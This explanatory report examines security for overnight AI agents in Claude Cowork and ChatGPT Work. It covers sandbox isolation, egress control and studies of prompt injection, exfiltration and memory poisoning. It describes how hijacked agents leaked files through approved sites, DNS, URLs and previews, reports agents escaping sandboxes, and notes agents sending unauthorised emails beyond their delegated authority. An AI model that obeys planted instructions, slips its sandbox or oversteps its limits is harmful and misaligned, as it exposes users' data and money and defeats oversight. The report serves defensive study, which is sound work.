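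Containers give weaker protection against this than microVMs because they share the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box* that a kernel flaw that affects one container affects them all. A microVM has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over one still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machines. ChatGPT Work uses microVMs, but Anthropic doesn't specify what type of sandbox each Cowork session gets. Even on separate machines, one customer's ChatGPT Work tasks can read each other's files in the shared workspace.

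Anthropic's block on private network addresses protects more than the user's computer. A hijacked agent on the photographer's laptop could look for other devices on her Wi-Fi, such as the backup drive with her wedding pictures, and one on an office laptop could look for the company's file server. Code in a cloud sandbox can't reach either. Anthropic also blocks access to its own internal systems and to "cloud-metadata" addresses, where a machine in a data centre can look up information about itself, sometimes including passwords for the operator's other systems.

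Anthropic restricts which public internet addresses a sandbox can contact, a measure called egress control. All outgoing traffic must pass through a proxy, which forwards requests only to addresses on an approved list. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so an attacker who controls everything inside still can't change the list. Enterprise organisations start with no network access.

A filter like this has to cover every route out. Before a computer connects to a website, it normally uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up the site's numeric address, and the lookup can carry a little data. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI in which a research agent in a training sandbox used DNS, which the network filter didn't cover, to reach an outside chatbot. Prompt Security's *Why organizations are choosing ChatGPT as their core GenAI platform* describes a similar flaw from early 2026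 that could leak ChatGPT conversations, even though OpenAI blocked direct outgoing requests.

The remaining two barriers limit what an attacker can steal and use later. Tokens are digital passes that programs use to identify themselves to each other. The tokens in a Cowork sandbox are valid only for that session and expire within hours, so they are much less useful to a thief than the API keys stolen from OpenClaw users.

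Connector tokens never enter the sandbox. When Claude searches the photographer's Gmail, one of Anthropic's servers outside the sandbox adds the Gmail token and makes the request. A malicious script could read every file in the sandbox without finding that token. But a hijacked agent doesn't need it, because the agent can search her email through that server while the session lasts.

Employers lose some oversight in exchange for these protections. Their security software runs on company computers, so it can't observe what happens in a cloud session. Administrators have to rely on the activity records that Anthropic supplies.

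### What isolation doesn't limit

Anthropic explains in its safety guide that sandbox isolation restricts where Claude's code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". Claude can still read email, browse websites and change files in connected folders, and an attacker who controls Claude can use the same access.

Egress control also has gaps that an administrator could easily miss. According to Anthropic, it doesn't apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, connectors or the Chrome extension. If a company sets network access to "none", scripts in the sandbox can't contact any website, but Claude can still open web pages. The company has to turn off web search and the Chrome extension separately.

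Even opening a web page can leak data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests and commonly logs it. If an attacker gets the agent to add a private detail to the end of an address, the detail appears in the log.

Anthropic reduces this risk by letting the fetching tool open only addresses that the user has shared or that came from a web search. Until July 2026, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site whose links let Claude spell out private information one page at a time, and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of past chats. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic had already found the problem internally and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links on fetched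 pages.

OpenAI has a comparable safeguard that checks whether an address is already in its search index. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that small leaks are still possible, because the choice of which known pages to open can convey information. This method is far too slow to steal a folder of photographs, but it doesn't take long to leak a password or an account number.

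### The lethal trifecta

Security researchers call the theft of data in this way exfiltration, which means moving private data out to someone who should not have it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for whether an agent is exposed to it. The agent is at risk if it has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written
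- a way to send data out

The theft fails if any one of them is missing. An agent that reads strangers' emails but has no private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that handles bank statements but never reads outside content won't receive the attacker's instructions.

| | Claude Cowork | ChatGPT Work in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Connected folders, email, online storage, memory of past chats | Uploaded files, folders from earlier tasks, connected apps, signed-in websites |
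| Untrusted content | Emails and documents from other people, web pages | Emails and documents from other people, web pages |
| A way to send data out | Approved sites, connectors, the browser | Any site by default (as of August 2026), connected apps, the cloud browser |

Both products have all three as soon as the photographer connects her email, because her inbox contains private messages and whatever strangers send her. They differ mainly in how easily code in the sandbox can send data out.

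In August, Willison tested how much internet access these sandboxes allow. Code in an ordinary ChatGPT chat couldn't reach the internet. Claude's sandbox could download software packages and copy projects from GitHub, but little else. ChatGPT Work let users set a list of allowed sites, but its default "appears to be open to all". Willison was enthusiastic about this because it let the agent download almost any program and use it with almost any website. It also lets a hijacked agent send a file straight to an attacker's server.

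OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to Willison or published a guide to Work's network settings. In September, *ChatGPT Work*, from the California university Chico State, still listed internet access for code among Work's features but didn't give the default list.

OpenAI is more cautious with Codex. As of May 2026, its *Agent internet access* describes settings that let programmers turn the internet off, allow only common sources of software, write their own list of allowed sites or allow everything. Programmers can also restrict the agent to requests that read from a site, which blocks ordinary uploads, though the agent can still send data in a web address. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* shows a warning label on the setting that turns network access on. OpenAI also restricts its own employees' use of Codex. A sample configuration in *Running Codex safely*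 automatically allows only a short list of sites and takes web search results from saved copies.

A strict list of allowed sites would make Work worse at many jobs people want it to do, such as collecting prices from sites nobody thought to list. But someone who uses it only to reconcile invoices takes on the risk of open internet access for little benefit, so they should set a list.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is meant for people who need stricter protection. It limits browsing to saved copies of pages, disables Agent mode and deep research, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse. On personal accounts, it also blocks some actions in connected apps. In June, Willison praised it for using fixed rules rather than relying on an AI model to judge whether a request is safe, because an attacker can fool the model. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't provide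 robust protection against a determined attacker.

Lockdown Mode may not help with Work, however. The late October version of OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* doesn't mention ChatGPT Work, and it states that the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex. A Work user therefore can't assume that turning the setting on closes the sandbox's connection to the internet.

### How files left Cowork through a permitted site

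A short list of approved sites is safer than an open connection, but it can fail if an attacker can receive files through one of those sites. PromptArmor demonstrated this two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. At the time, Cowork ran on the user's computer in a virtual machine that blocked almost all outgoing connections but allowed those to Anthropic's own service.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which a user connected a folder of confidential property documents, uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Claude to analyse the folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

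The network filter checked which company would receive the file, but not which customer's account. Anybody can open an Anthropic account, so approving Anthropic's address let an attacker receive the file in their own account.

The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a different test, PromptArmor also used the same weakness to get Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting hidden instructions, to leak customer records. A better model may have made the attack harder, but data could still get out when the model made a mistake.

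The weakness was older than Cowork. PromptArmor credits Johann Rehberger with finding it in Claude's chat app. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* dates the discovery to October 2025 but names Claude Code as the affected product. Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but had not fixed it.

After PromptArmor published its test, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that the fix is complete. Cowork's cloud sessions now send their traffic through the proxy outside the sandbox, but that doesn't solve the problem unless the proxy also checks whose account each request uses. Anthropic's overview of the architecture doesn't specify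 whether it does.

Other companies have had similar trouble with approved lists, which can be short and still contain a bad entry. In a September 2025 case from Willison's collection, researchers got customer data out of Salesforce's Agentforce by registering an expired web domain that Salesforce still trusted. In November 2025, PromptArmor found that Google's coding program Antigravity allowed connections to a public site where anyone can record incoming requests.

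### One poisoned invoice under three network settings

Suppose the photographer asks a cloud agent to check a new supplier's invoice against her bank statement and prepare a list of payments. The invoice contains hidden instructions to send the statement to an attacker and replace another supplier's account number with the attacker's. The table covers the case where the agent obeys, and the next section covers how often models do.

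| What the attacker wants | No network access for code | Short list of approved sites | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the agent read the statement | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Receive it at the attacker's own website | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
| Receive it in an account on an approved site | Blocked | Possible if the proxy doesn't check accounts | Possible |
| Receive it by email | Possible if the agent can send email without approval | Possible if the agent can send email without approval | Possible if the agent can send email without approval |
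| Change the account number in the payment list | Possible | Possible | Possible |

If the sandbox has no network access, the agent can still read the invoice and the statement, but any script that tries to upload the statement fails. The agent might then try Gmail, which goes through the provider's servers and bypasses the sandbox's network rules. With Cowork's default settings, the photographer would have a chance to refuse the use of Gmail.

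With a short list of allowed sites, an upload to the attacker's server also fails, so the attacker needs a gap like the one PromptArmor found. If the agent has open access, the first upload could succeed within seconds of it opening the invoice. The photographer might still receive a payment list that looks correct in the morning and never learn that the agent had sent the statement to the attacker.

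The change to the payment list works under all three settings because no data has to leave the sandbox. If she doesn't notice the new account number, she sends the money to the attacker herself. Willison's test covers data theft, so an agent can pass it and still be open to this kind of fraud. Under Anthropic's broader rule of thumb, an agent is at risk when it can read untrusted content and take actions that could harm the user, which would include editing the payment list.

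Data can also leave through the agent's finished work. Microsoft allowed Copilot Cowork to send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and a hijacked agent could include an image stored on an outside website. When the user opened the message, their computer contacted that website, which could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports a high success rate, even with Claude Opus 4.7. Egress control on the sandbox wouldn't have stopped the leak, because the request came from the user's computer.

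### Flaws disclosed since July 2026

Several flaws disclosed since ChatGPT Work's launch were in the web pages and apps around the agent. In July, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a flaw in the tool companies use to build shared ChatGPT agents. An attacker could have used a single phishing link to create a malicious agent.

Lockdown Mode also had a flaw involving HTML previews, the small working web pages that ChatGPT can display inside a conversation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a specially written preview could get around the mode's restrictions and send chat data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. The security company Check Point found the flaw in the desktop app, and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September, according to Capstone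 Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*. Willison had praised the mode's rules for not depending on a model's judgement, but they still depended on OpenAI having found every way data could leave.

In October, researchers at the security company Parameter found a more serious problem with the same previews. An attacker could share a ChatGPT conversation containing hidden code, which would run with access to the account of anyone who opened the link while signed in. In *Do the Math*, Goyal (2026) confirmed that the code could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to another server. It could also take other actions as the victim. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October and paid the researchers $5,000. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) considered that rather low for such a serious problem.

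Neither preview attack required breaking out of a microVM. Goyal's attack used the victim's own signed-in session, so a perfect sandbox around the agent wouldn't have protected the conversations saved in the account. Keeping agents' work online carries this risk even when there is no prompt injection and the agent does nothing wrong.

The microVMs themselves may still be insecure, even though these flaws were elsewhere. A provider can fix an escape route in its own data centre without telling anyone, and the escape of OpenAI's agent in July had already shown that a capable model can find a way out of a sandbox.

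### Keeping keys outside and signing a record

Even if the provider's sandbox works as intended, the user has to trust the provider's account of which sites an agent contacted overnight. Tracekit Box, an open-source system for coding agents, is meant to produce a record that other people can check. It also keeps passwords and access keys away from the agent, much as Anthropic does with connector tokens.

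Each job runs in a microVM with no network card. The agent can reach the internet only by passing a request to a program on the host, the computer that runs the microVM. Suppose an agent needs to use GitHub, and its owner has put GitHub on the approved list:

1. The host looks up GitHub's address itself, so the agent can't leak data through DNS, and refuses any address on a private network.
2. A separate program called the signer checks the request against its rules and signs a record of the decision. The agent has no access to the signer.
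3. The proxy on the host opens the connection. The agent has only a meaningless placeholder for the GitHub key, and the proxy replaces it with the real key on the way out.

If the agent asks for a site that isn't on the list, the request waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Overnight, it will usually fail because nobody is there to approve it, which is safer but may leave the job unfinished.

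The proxy sends each key only to the sites the owner has linked it to. If the agent puts the placeholder in another part of the request, the proxy blocks it on any connection it can read. The placeholder might get out on encrypted connections the proxy can't read, but a thief couldn't use it.

When the job ends, the owner can export the signed records as a single file. Each record is linked to the previous one, so anyone with the file and its verification data can detect later changes without contacting Tracekit's developers. In a demonstration, the file contained 102 records, covering 7 commands and 39 connections. Tracekit Box held one connection for approval and refused two. The system also stops the job if it can't save a record of something important, such as the use of a key.

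Tracekit Box's signatures give the agent's owner evidence of where the agent went, while OpenAI's signatures on cloud browser requests are meant for the websites that receive them.

Ghosh reports that the system passed all 13 of its end-to-end tests, which included blocking an unlisted site and keeping a key out of the microVM. Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws, all since fixed. In the worst one, the proxy could have sent a real key to the wrong website while the signed record named the right one, so a signature doesn't guarantee that the record is accurate.

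The tests were also scripted, and nobody has yet put a capable agent inside Tracekit Box and told it to escape. Ghosh hasn't measured how much slowdown the checks cause.

Tracekit Box restricts which sites an agent may contact but doesn't check what the agent sends them. If Anthropic's service were on the approved list, nothing in the published design would clearly stop an upload like the one in PromptArmor's test, which went to an attacker's account. The record of connections might help someone discover the upload afterwards. When the proxy can read a connection to an AI model's service, the record includes the type of request as well as the site. For most other encrypted connections, it shows little more than the site's name.

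The record also protects better against a dishonest agent than against a dishonest operator. In the set-up Ghosh tested, another program under the same user account on the host could have forged records. If Anthropic or OpenAI adopted this design, the photographer would still have to trust the company that ran the signer, unless an independent organisation also confirmed the records.

She can't add Tracekit Box to Cowork or ChatGPT Work, because both run on the provider's machines. Companies that build their own agents can buy Cloudflare sandboxes with programmable proxies, which can control outgoing requests and record what an agent contacts.

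## What goes wrong when an agent reads untrusted content with nobody watching?

An unattended agent can carry out an attacker's instructions before the user notices anything wrong. It can also save false information that later runs treat as if it came from the user. In a July 2026 test of agents that check email in the background, one malicious message could plant a false memory without any hint of it in the agent's replies, then change a later answer. This worked in 71% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. Neither that test nor the four related memory studies described below included Claude Cowork or ChatGPT Work.

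### What the user would have caught

Suppose a new supplier's PDF contains a hidden instruction to record a different bank account for the photographer's usual print shop. If she is at her desk, she might notice the odd document or see Claude mention an account change, and stop the task. If Claude reads the PDF at 3 a.m., she isn't there to intervene, and the morning report may list only the supplier's total.

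The false account number can then remain in persistent state, meaning the files, memory, logins and settings that carry over from one run to the next. When she asks the agent a month later to prepare a payment to the print shop, it finds the number in its notes. The PDF is no longer in the conversation, so a filter that checks incoming documents for hidden instructions has nothing to detect. She also has little reason to connect the payment with an invoice from a different company.

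### When a stranger can start the run

A scheduled task reads an attacker's email only at its next run, but an event-triggered task can start as soon as the email arrives. If the photographer sets ChatGPT Work to respond to every new Gmail message, anyone who knows her address can start the agent while she is asleep. She can limit the task to emails from her accountant, but someone who breaks into the accountant's account can still trigger it.

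Triggers also let an attacker try repeatedly. OpenAI's cap of 30 event-triggered runs an hour still allows 240 between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. A flood of junk email might use up the cap, so the accountant's real request goes unanswered.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, modelled an office assistant that wakes when an email or calendar invitation arrives. In one example, an attacker emails a false new address for a colleague. The agent saves the address, and the next time the user asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents saved the attacker's content about 98% of the time, and it influenced a later task about 60% of the time.

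The 98% is less surprising given that agents with long-term memory tend to keep a record of every interaction. Torres and colleagues propose stricter rules on what an agent may save and a second check whenever it retrieves a memory. They report that these measures greatly reduced the attack's success while the agents remained useful.

### How background reading changed later advice

In March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that an attacker can mislead an agent with ordinary misinformation, without hidden instructions. They studied OpenClaw's heartbeat, a half-hourly check that by default ran in the same session as the owner's conversation. If a check found nothing urgent, OpenClaw hid the agent's all-clear reply from the owner. But whatever the agent had read during the check stayed in the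 session, where it could affect how the agent handled the owner's next request.

The researchers describe how a false claim that an agent comes across can enter its memory and later lead it to give bad advice. The memory can be short-term (the current session) or long-term (files that OpenClaw can use in later sessions).

To test each step safely, they built MissClaw, a private copy of Moltbook, which is a Reddit-style social network used mostly by AI agents. They planted false posts in three areas:

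- **Software security:** a post recommended a version of a real software package that has a known security flaw.
- **Finance:** a post praised one of two invented cryptocurrency services and left out its hidden weakness.
- **Academic references:** a forum discussion cited a paper that doesn't exist.

Each agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and had one of five personalities. After a heartbeat led an agent to read a false post, the researchers asked it for related help, such as which version of the package to install. When the post seemed to come from a moderator and every commenter agreed with it, the "Bold" agent followed the false information 61% of the time, the highest rate of the five, compared with 17% for the "Skeptical" agent.

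Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the moderator's name, and one person can easily fake that agreement by opening several accounts. Web search didn't reliably help, because the agents could choose whether to use it and some still believed the post after searching.

The researchers then tested whether the false information could persist into a new session. Before the first session ended, they asked the agent to save its notes, using requests that ranged from vague to explicit.

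| Request to the agent | Saved the false information | Acted on it in a new session | Acted on it with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| A polite request to save what it had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| A request to review the session and save useful findings to its memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

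The peak rates of 91% and 76% come from tests in which the heartbeat sent the agent straight to the false post, which favored the attacker. When the researchers put one false post among 19 harmless ones, the same explicit request led the agent to save the false information 29% of the time and act on it 18% of the time. With web search, the agent acted on the false information 11% of the time. These lower figures are more relevant to an owner whose agent browses an ordinary feed, though 18% is still a lot for a false post that the owner never saw.

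Zhang and colleagues tested the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A fix proposed on 16 February, which OpenClaw later adopted, removes all-clear heartbeats from the saved conversation. They didn't repeat their tests on the fixed version, so their percentages may not apply to it. They argue that the main weakness remains as long as heartbeats share a session with the owner. For example, the fix would presumably leave a heartbeat in the saved conversation if it found something worth reporting.

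### A false memory that the owner never sees

In July, much the same team published an attack that does use hidden instructions. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put one malicious email in an inbox of harmless ones. They counted the attack as a success only if the agent saved a false memory, gave the owner no hint of it, and answered a question differently in a new session because of it.

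Crude emails that asked the agent to save something silently never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the researchers trained a model to write more effective ones. They tested its emails on their own simulated agent and rewarded wording that got the agent to save a memory without mentioning it. The trained model then had one attempt at each of 56 new cases, with no feedback from the real agent.

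| Model behind the agent | Success when the agent checked email in the background | Success when the owner asked it to check |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

The owner's absence helped the attacker with every model, though for different reasons. GPT-5.4 saved the false memory about equally often whether or not the owner was waiting, but about 18% of its replies to a waiting owner revealed the attack, while its background runs never did. Sonnet 4.6 was also less likely to save the memory at all when the owner had asked it to check the inbox.

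The researchers measured these rates on 108 of their 200 original cases, keeping only those in which a false memory, inserted directly, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. A false memory picked at random would do harm less often.

A security filter that looks for hidden instructions missed 92% of the malicious emails. Another, which reviews everything the agent did, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on Anthropic's agent software.

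A much simpler measure worked better. The researchers added a sentence to the owner's request that told the agent to list what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the attack's full success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory 67.9% of the time, but it usually disclosed this in its list. The researchers tested this only on email checks the owner had requested. The photographer could add the same sentence to the prompt for an overnight task, but it would help only if she read the list and deleted the memory.

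### Planted instructions that wait

Many safety tests check whether an agent does something harmful during the same task in which it is attacked. *PLANT, PERSIST, TRIGGER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a "Sleeper Attack", in which an agent reads malicious content during one task and does the harm during a later, innocent one.

The 1,896 test cases ran on seven models with simulated tools and covered harms such as unauthorised payments and leaked personal data. The attacker's content could survive in the conversation, in the agent's memory or in one of its skills. The table gives the average success rates across the seven models.

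| What the attacker plants | Harm during the same request | Harm later, through the conversation | Harm later, through memory | Harm later, through a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to carry out later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to get missing details from the user first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

A model that resists an immediate attack can still be easy to fool later. GPT-5.4 acted on false facts in 0.7% of the immediate tests but in 63.3% of the delayed tests that used skills.

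False facts worked well as an attack because the agent didn't have to do anything unusual. In one case, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the correct tool but deleted the wrong product, because the product number it had saved came from an attacker.

A failed attack could also succeed later. With Qwen3.5-Plus, 41.0% of the instructions that had reached the agent's memory caused harm at the first suitable request. When the researchers retried the rest in a new session, the total rose to 85.6%. The best of three defences, a monitor that could block suspicious changes to memory and skills, cut the overall attack success rate on four of the models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

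Simulated tools can make an attack look easier or harder than it is, so the researchers also ran a smaller test in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with real files, databases and web pages. About 40% of the attacks succeeded against each of the two models they tried.

In September, *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, both running locally. The researchers hid a rule in the middle of a quiz question and asked the agent to answer the question. One rule, worded like a request from the user, was to invite a certain email address to every calendar event the agent created. Other rules had the agent leak emails, shared documents or the contents of forms.

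OpenClaw saved the rules 73.7% of the time and Claude Code 66.9%. In later sessions, OpenClaw followed them 55.5% of the time and Claude Code 81.7%. The later tests seem to have started with the rules already in memory, which would explain why Claude Code's second figure is higher than its first. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results don't show how often Claude Code would be fooled when running on Claude.

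The agents were less likely to save rules from PDFs than from plain text. OpenClaw saved 99.4% of the rules it received as text but 67.2% of those in PDFs. This may be because opening a PDF takes a separate step that marks the content as coming from outside.

The researchers also tried a warning in the prompt that told the agent not to save outside rules, or share information because of a saved rule, unless the user confirmed it. In the calendar test, this cut the share of PDF rules that Claude Code saved from 83.3% to 6.7%. Once a rule was in memory, the warning made almost no difference, and both agents still followed the rule about 97% of the time. Someone who suspects an attack should look through the agent's memory and delete anything unfamiliar, because a more careful prompt may not stop the agent from following rules it has already saved.

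### Which results apply to cloud products

Whether these attacks would work on Cowork or ChatGPT Work depends on how information gets from one run to the next. Destroying a Cowork sandbox after each session removes anything an attacker left in it, but doesn't remove a false memory or undo a change to an online spreadsheet.

The closest evidence comes from the July study, in which Zhang and colleagues turned off the memory files in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent and connected both to Mem0, a separate memory database. The attack still succeeded in 85.7% of background runs, so keeping memory apart from the agent's other files doesn't by itself prevent the attack.

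But the agent could still write to Mem0 directly. Shlok found that in ChatGPT Work, a background process writes the user's memory profile and the agent can't edit it. An attacker would have to get a false claim into the conversation, and the process would then have to save it to the profile. None of the studies tested that step.

| What later runs can use | Finding from the studies | Closest equivalent in a cloud product |
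|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | Background reading changed OpenClaw's later advice | ChatGPT heartbeats that resume a conversation; most scheduled runs start a new one |
| Saved memory | False memories lasted into new sessions, in files and in Mem0 | The memory that Cowork shares with chats; ChatGPT's memory profile |
| Saved instructions | Agents often reused planted skills | Scripts in ChatGPT Work's scratch folders |
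| Saved facts | Agents acted on false facts more often than on planted instructions | A spreadsheet that each run reads and updates |

The spreadsheet risk involves the least guesswork. The photographer may keep a supplier list in Google Sheets so that on each scheduled run the agent can check what it did last time. If a hijacked run changes an account number there, the agent will treat the new number as her own data on the next run, whichever product she uses and however well its memory is protected.

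### How often current models give in

The newest models are much better at resisting hidden instructions than the ones in these studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, which means attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. The improvement matters for unattended work because Astra also powers OpenAI's always-on Dots.

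The attacks came from an automated system similar to the one OpenAI used to train Astra, so a person with a new idea might attack it more successfully. The test covered instructions that try to redirect the agent, but it doesn't show how Astra would treat a plausible false fact, or whether something it read could affect what it does days later.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 than attacks typed directly into a chat. Hidden attacks are also the kind an overnight task is most likely to encounter.

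Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt injection test run by Gray Swan, an outside security company. VentureBeat reports more detailed figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February. One type of attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model was controlling a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

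Opus 4.6 is now an old model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. But the February figures are still useful because they show how much the risk depends on the type of task and the number of attempts.

### Why a small risk adds up

If an attack has a 1% chance of success each time the agent reads malicious content, it has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 independent reads. This is because the chance that it fails every time is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. In general, if the chance per read is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent reads is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

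The table uses the assumed 1% alongside the two failure rates from OpenAI's tests.

| Chance of success per exposed run | After 10 runs | After 50 runs | After 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra's test result) | 2% | 10% | 27% |
| 1% (assumed) | 10% | 39% | 78% |
| 3.77% (its predecessor's test result) | 32% | 85% | More than 99% |

Only runs that read an attacker's content count as attack attempts. A weekly report would take almost three years to reach 150 runs, and most of those would probably not include an attack. OpenClaw's heartbeat reaches 150 runs in just over three days. An attacker who can trigger a ChatGPT Work task by email could cause 150 runs in five hours at the maximum rate, if each email started its own run.

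Real attempts aren't independent, however. An attack on Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% chance of success on one attempt and took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, a level it would have passed after eight if the attempts were independent. This is probably because some attacks succeed easily against a model and others almost always fail, so sending the same failed email again adds little. An attacker who changes the wording each time gets more from repetition, and so does one who sends a single email to thousands of people.

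### Will agents always be vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that better training can't completely solve the problem because an agent often has to act on claims it can't check. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund only if the approval is real, but an attacker who invented the approval could send an identical email.

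An agent that sees the same information in a genuine request and a fake one has to treat them the same way. If it approves 90% of such requests, it will approve 90% of the fakes and wrongly refuse 10% of the genuine ones. A stricter agent would stop more attacks but also block more real work.

The researchers tested this on an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for a summary, but ordinary emails that falsely claimed permission got the assistant to send a reply in 0.67% of cases. A second instance of Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the emails, with up to 15 attempts in each of three separate series. The second instance succeeded in 96.7% of cases, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user and quoting it in the email.

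That attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions and learn from each failure, which a stranger who emails the photographer can't normally do. But the finished emails worked unchanged on other models, including 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4, so an attacker could practise on one agent and send the result to another.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their argument applies only when the agent can't tell a true claim from a false one, and that their proof doesn't show such cases will always exist. A digital signature can confirm who sent a message, company records can confirm an approval, and the agent can ask the user. But each check covers only some claims, and the user is hardest to reach when the agent is working overnight.

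OpenAI's test results are another reason to doubt the "always" in the title. Training has made hidden instructions fail far more often, though it can't establish whether a department head approved a refund. People also fall for fake invoices, so companies require a second signature for large payments. An agent that is sometimes fooled can still be useful if one mistake isn't enough to empty a bank account.

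### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is trying to trick them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests at once, one within the agent's authority, such as updating a project tracker, and one beyond it, such as confirming a deal with an outside supplier.

GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. The agents seemed to treat permission for one request as permission for both. When the user had said that messages to outsiders needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 never sent the email, and GPT-5.2 sent it in 12% of cases. The photographer could add a similar rule to every scheduled task that can send email.

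Agents were also more careful once they had seen examples of normal work. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated, but only 7.0% after it had handled some legitimate requests from the same person. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. A scheduled task that starts a new conversation each time may lack these examples, so its saved prompt has to explain the limits.

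These were constructed tests, and real mistakes are harder to count. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks in a simulation, and GPT-6 Astra's behaviour led to about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor's. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to lose data or make unauthorised purchases. Six days after publishing the results, it added a caution that seeing no failures in testing doesn't prove the model is reliable in other situations.

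After one of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tightened its internal controls, which now include automatic monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. It also monitors Astra for misbehaviour when customers use it with tools. Monitoring may catch an agent that tries to get around its restrictions, but it may miss one that pays the wrong account because of a false note in a spreadsheet, since the payment can look like part of the agent's job.

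## How can an absent user grant permission, check the work and stop it?

An absent user can approve actions from a phone, let a second AI model review them, or decide before the run what the agent may do. Deciding beforehand suits overnight work best, because nobody has to be awake and the limits don't depend on a model judging every action correctly. But it takes the most preparation, and the settings in Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work don't let users set some limits they would want, such as a list of permitted email recipients.

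### Waiting, or acting unchecked

Suppose the photographer schedules a task for 2 a.m. that totals the week's invoices and emails the figure to her accountant. If ChatGPT needs her approval to send the email, OpenAI says it pauses the task until she reviews the request, so the accountant gets nothing until the photographer wakes up. If it doesn't need her approval, the email goes out on time, but malicious instructions in an invoice might also make the agent send out a bank statement.

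Anthropic advises people not to schedule tasks that use sensitive files, send messages or make purchases. This advice is sensible, but it rules out the photographer's email and many other jobs people want done overnight.

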